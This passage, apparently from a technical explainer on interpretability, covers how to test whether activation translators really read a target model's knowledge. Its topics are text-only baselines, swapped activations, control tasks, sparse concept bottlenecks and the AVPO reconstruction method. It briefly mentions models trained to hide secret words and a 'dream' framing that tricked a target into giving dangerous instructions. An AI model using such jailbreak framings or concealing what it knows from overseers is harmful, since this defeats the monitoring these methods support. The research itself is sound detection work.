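The easiest precaution is to have a model answer the same questions without the activations. If a model given only the text does as well as the translator, the translator's score is not evidence of privileged information. This check requires no new training, but the comparison has to be fair. It also evaluates performance across a set of questions rather than any particular answer.

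Li and colleagues' results for Ministral show how an unfair baseline can mislead. On the plausible version of PersonaQA, the trained translator named the country correctly 100% of the time, and the text-only model 3% of the time. But the translator's accuracy fell to 1% when the researchers shuffled the attributes, so the gap doesn't show that it read the target's knowledge. The text-only model scored poorly because it mostly refused to answer or gave chatty replies that ran past the 20-token limit. A fairer baseline would have the same training in short answers as the translator and differ only in receiving text instead of activations.

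The comparison with a text-only model can also be unfair to the translator if the translator sees too few activations. Bauer and colleagues recommend giving it activations from at least 20 tokens. They write questions that the visible text should not answer, which removes some of the text-only model's advantage. Even so, they say that in many settings one could get the same insight from the target's written reasoning.

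### Swapped activations and swapped models

Another test keeps the question and replaces the activations with those from a different input. If the score hardly changes, the translator was not using the activations. Denamganaï's baseline for natural language autoencoders worked this way, and it can be applied to other methods. When an activation oracle described each activation in response to one general request, its descriptions closed 19% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The logit lens, a simple method that lists the words an activation most favours, closed at most 7%.

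Swapping targets can reveal words that a translator uses too readily. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines models that each hide a different secret word. A description of how a model's activations differ from those of its original version should mention that model's secret word and none of the others. Most false mentions were rare, but "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of Qwen models that were hiding something else. This explained much of the apparent success with "book". The test counted a word if it appeared in any of four samples, which gives common words more chances to be counted. If "book" had appeared in 70% of the descriptions of the model that was hiding it, the gain with Denamganaï's correction would be (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 50%.

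Swapping inputs cannot detect a translator that combines text inversion with its own knowledge. If researchers replace the activations for a text about Italy with those for a text about Japan, the answer will change from "the euro" to "the yen" even if the translator supplies both currencies itself, because it uses the activations only to identify the country.

A better test keeps the input the same and changes the target's knowledge. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that Mohammad Aziz is French and another that he is Chinese, then give both copies the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz". If the question and the translator also stayed the same, a reliable change in the answer from "France" to "China" could only come from the targets. A translator that relied on its own associations would output "Pakistan" both times. Li and colleagues suggest a similar test using inputs to which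 the target and the translator respond differently.

This kind of test is easier to run in a laboratory than in an audit. The owner of the SmartVault has one predictor and doesn't know what it believes, so she can't train a second with the opposite belief. She could use laboratory tests to choose a translator, but would then have to trust it on questions she hadn't tested.

### Facts that only the target knows

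Made-up facts prevent the translator from answering from memory, but they also make the answer harder to produce. To answer "Braiseroast", the translator has to recover the target's knowledge and spell a word it has never seen, and it scores 0 if it fails at either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* points out that an oracle may also give the right word a substantial probability, or write a closely related word, without producing the exact answer. The score of 0.00 on the made-up version therefore doesn't show that the translator extracted nothing.

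Shuffled attributes, such as "France" and "skiing", and secret words, such as "moon", avoid the spelling problem. The translator already knows these words but cannot know in advance which one belongs to which person or model. Activation oracles can sometimes recover the secret words.

The drawback is that researchers have to plant the facts, and a planted fact may not resemble one that a model acquires in ordinary training. For example, Karvonen and colleagues' targets could barely answer yes-or-no questions about the facts they had learned. The oracles for the Llama and Qwen models answered those questions more accurately than the targets did, perhaps because the oracles found information that the targets could not easily use in that format.

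Li and colleagues also suggest choosing a target whose training data end later than the translator's, so that the target's data cover events the translator's do not. This method doesn't require planting any information, but the two models can't be copies with the same training. Li and colleagues had difficulty using one model to interpret another. When Ministral interpreted Llama's activations, its accuracy was between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six kinds of fact, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 when Llama interpreted its own. The Universal Activation Verbalizer has since worked much better across models, but mainly on questions about the content of short input texts.

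### Control tasks

Probes have a version of the same problem, because a flexible probe can learn the answers itself instead of finding them in the activations. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. Suppose a probe labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, the researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The activations have no reason to encode these labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

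selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points. Another that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points. The second probe is slightly less accurate on the real task, but its accuracy is better evidence that the activations encode the difference between nouns and verbs.

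Li and colleagues compare their shuffled attributes to a control task. They could also run a control for their linear probe by reassigning the attributes at random after training the target, then retraining the probe. The retrained probe's accuracy on new people would show how much of the original 0.25 accuracy came from guessing common values.

Control tasks require a second round of training, and they are less informative when the translator is a language model than when it is a probe. They measure how easily the translator can memorise new labels during the experiment. A language model learned its facts about currencies and athletes before the experiment, so it could do badly on random labels and still answer every real question from memory.

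### A sparse bottleneck

Another approach limits the information that passes from the target to the translator so that people can inspect it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) splits the translator into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each token's activation into a short list of active concepts, without access to the question. The decoder, a copy of the target with a small set of extra weights, receives the question and the concepts but not the original activation.

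The encoder has 32,768 concepts, each with its own direction in the space of activations. For an activation a, it computes

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

W_enc and b give each concept a score. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb converts the result into a form the decoder can use.

To train the encoder and decoder, Huang and colleagues divided web passages into three segments of 16 tokens. The target received the first two, the encoder received the target's activations for the second, and the decoder had to predict the third. During a long training run, nearly a third of the concepts stopped being used by any token, so they added a loss term that revived them. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumed about its user, such as the user's job.

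The restriction barely reduced performance on questions about users' age and gender, which the researchers had left out of this training. With enough text in the first stage, the system matched a LatentQA translator that saw the full activations. In one harder task, users tricked the target into giving dangerous instructions, for example by presenting them as part of a dream. The restricted decoder recognised the harmful purpose in 50% of the dream cases, and every other method did so in fewer than 30%. With a more complicated trick, removing the restriction more than tripled the decoder's performance, so the concepts were missing information that the activations contained.

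People can compare the decoder's answers with the active concepts, each of which has an automatically written description. When the target refused 50 harmful requests, its refusals usually cited the user's safety. The decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time, and in 48 cases one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. When the target answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the decoder's explanation was that the target was thinking about dates. Date concepts were active more than 90% of the time, and earlier work had corrected this error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

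The evidence about dates is stronger, because changing the neurons changed the answer. The description of the legal concept also mentioned full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active in many texts that have nothing to do with liability. Comparing the refusals with responses to harmless requests would help test this. Even if the concept were specific to the law, its activity would not show that the target refused for legal reasons, because bombs and bank robberies are legal matters anyway.

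The bottleneck doesn't prevent text inversion either. There are about 2¹⁹⁶ ways to choose 16 concepts from 32,768, so the choice can carry up to 196 bits per token, before counting the strength of each concept. Identifying one of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary takes only 17 bits. The encoder could use this capacity to preserve the text, though it might not. The decoder also keeps all the knowledge of the model it was copied from. If the concepts indicate Italy, it can still answer a question about currency with "the euro", although a reader might notice that no active concept concerns money.

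### Writing out the recovered text

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) make text inversion an explicit step. Their method, AVPO, uses one model to write out the text that an activation seems to represent, without seeing any question. A separate model then answers questions from that text, without access to the activation. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the recovered text was already wrong or the second model added something that wasn't in it.

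The first model learns to reconstruct texts of up to 64 tokens from the activation for the last token. In a second stage, it writes eight versions of each text, and the researchers score them:

reward = 0.35 × gist + 0.35 × detail + 0.30 × names and numbers

The first two parts of the score depend on whether another model can use the version to answer a general question and a detailed one about the original. The third measures how well the version's names and numbers match the original's. Training then makes the model more likely to write the higher-scoring versions.

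On Llama-3.1-8B's activations, this raised the average score for answering questions from 0.458 to 0.608. The best competing method, the Universal Activation Verbalizer, scored 0.492. The comparison may favour AVPO, because the language model that supplied its training rewards also graded this test. In a further test, on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, the researchers used fixed rules instead of a language model to check names, ages and sexes:

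| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 8% | 87% | 32% | 100% |
| AVPO, first stage only | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
| AVPO, both stages | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
| Answering without the summary | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

AVPO invented far fewer names than the other methods, mainly because it usually gave none. When the full version did give a name, it was right about 3 times in 13. The other methods had to answer a direct question about the patient's name, and nearly always gave a name. A translator's knowledge of common names is most misleading here, because an invented name looks as plausible as a real one.

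The second stage of training made some results worse. The full version identified the patient's sex correctly no more often than a model that answered without the summary, although the version trained only on the first stage was almost always right. The reconstructions also became repetitive. In the main test, the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28%.

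AVPO also doesn't eliminate the influence of stored knowledge. The first model can fill a gap in the text with a likely phrase, and the second can answer "the euro" after reading about Italy. A more basic limitation for eliciting latent knowledge is that AVPO is trained to reconstruct the input text. If the predictor concludes from a plan that the diamond will disappear, but the plan doesn't mention this, including the conclusion makes the reconstruction less accurate. AVPO is therefore better suited to checking what an activation preserves of the input than to finding what the predictor has inferred from the input.

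### The knowledge a translator needs

A translator with less knowledge would have less to fill gaps with, but it could also express less. A linear probe contains almost no knowledge of the world, so it cannot make up a patient's name, but it can output only the categories in its training labels. Li and colleagues note that in the original Patchscopes work, more expressive reading models gave more informative descriptions. That expressiveness also lets a model write a fluent answer when the activation contains no answer.

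When questions are about invented people, researchers can separate the knowledge needed to express an answer from the knowledge that gives it away. A translator can have knowledge of France without having access to the target's belief about where Mohammad Aziz comes from. This separation is much harder for scientific questions, because understanding the terms often means knowing the facts. To explain an attack that exploits transistors, the SmartVault's translator needs a lot of knowledge about how transistors behave. That knowledge might let it work out the attack from the plan alone, so a correct explanation would not show that the predictor had predicted the attack.
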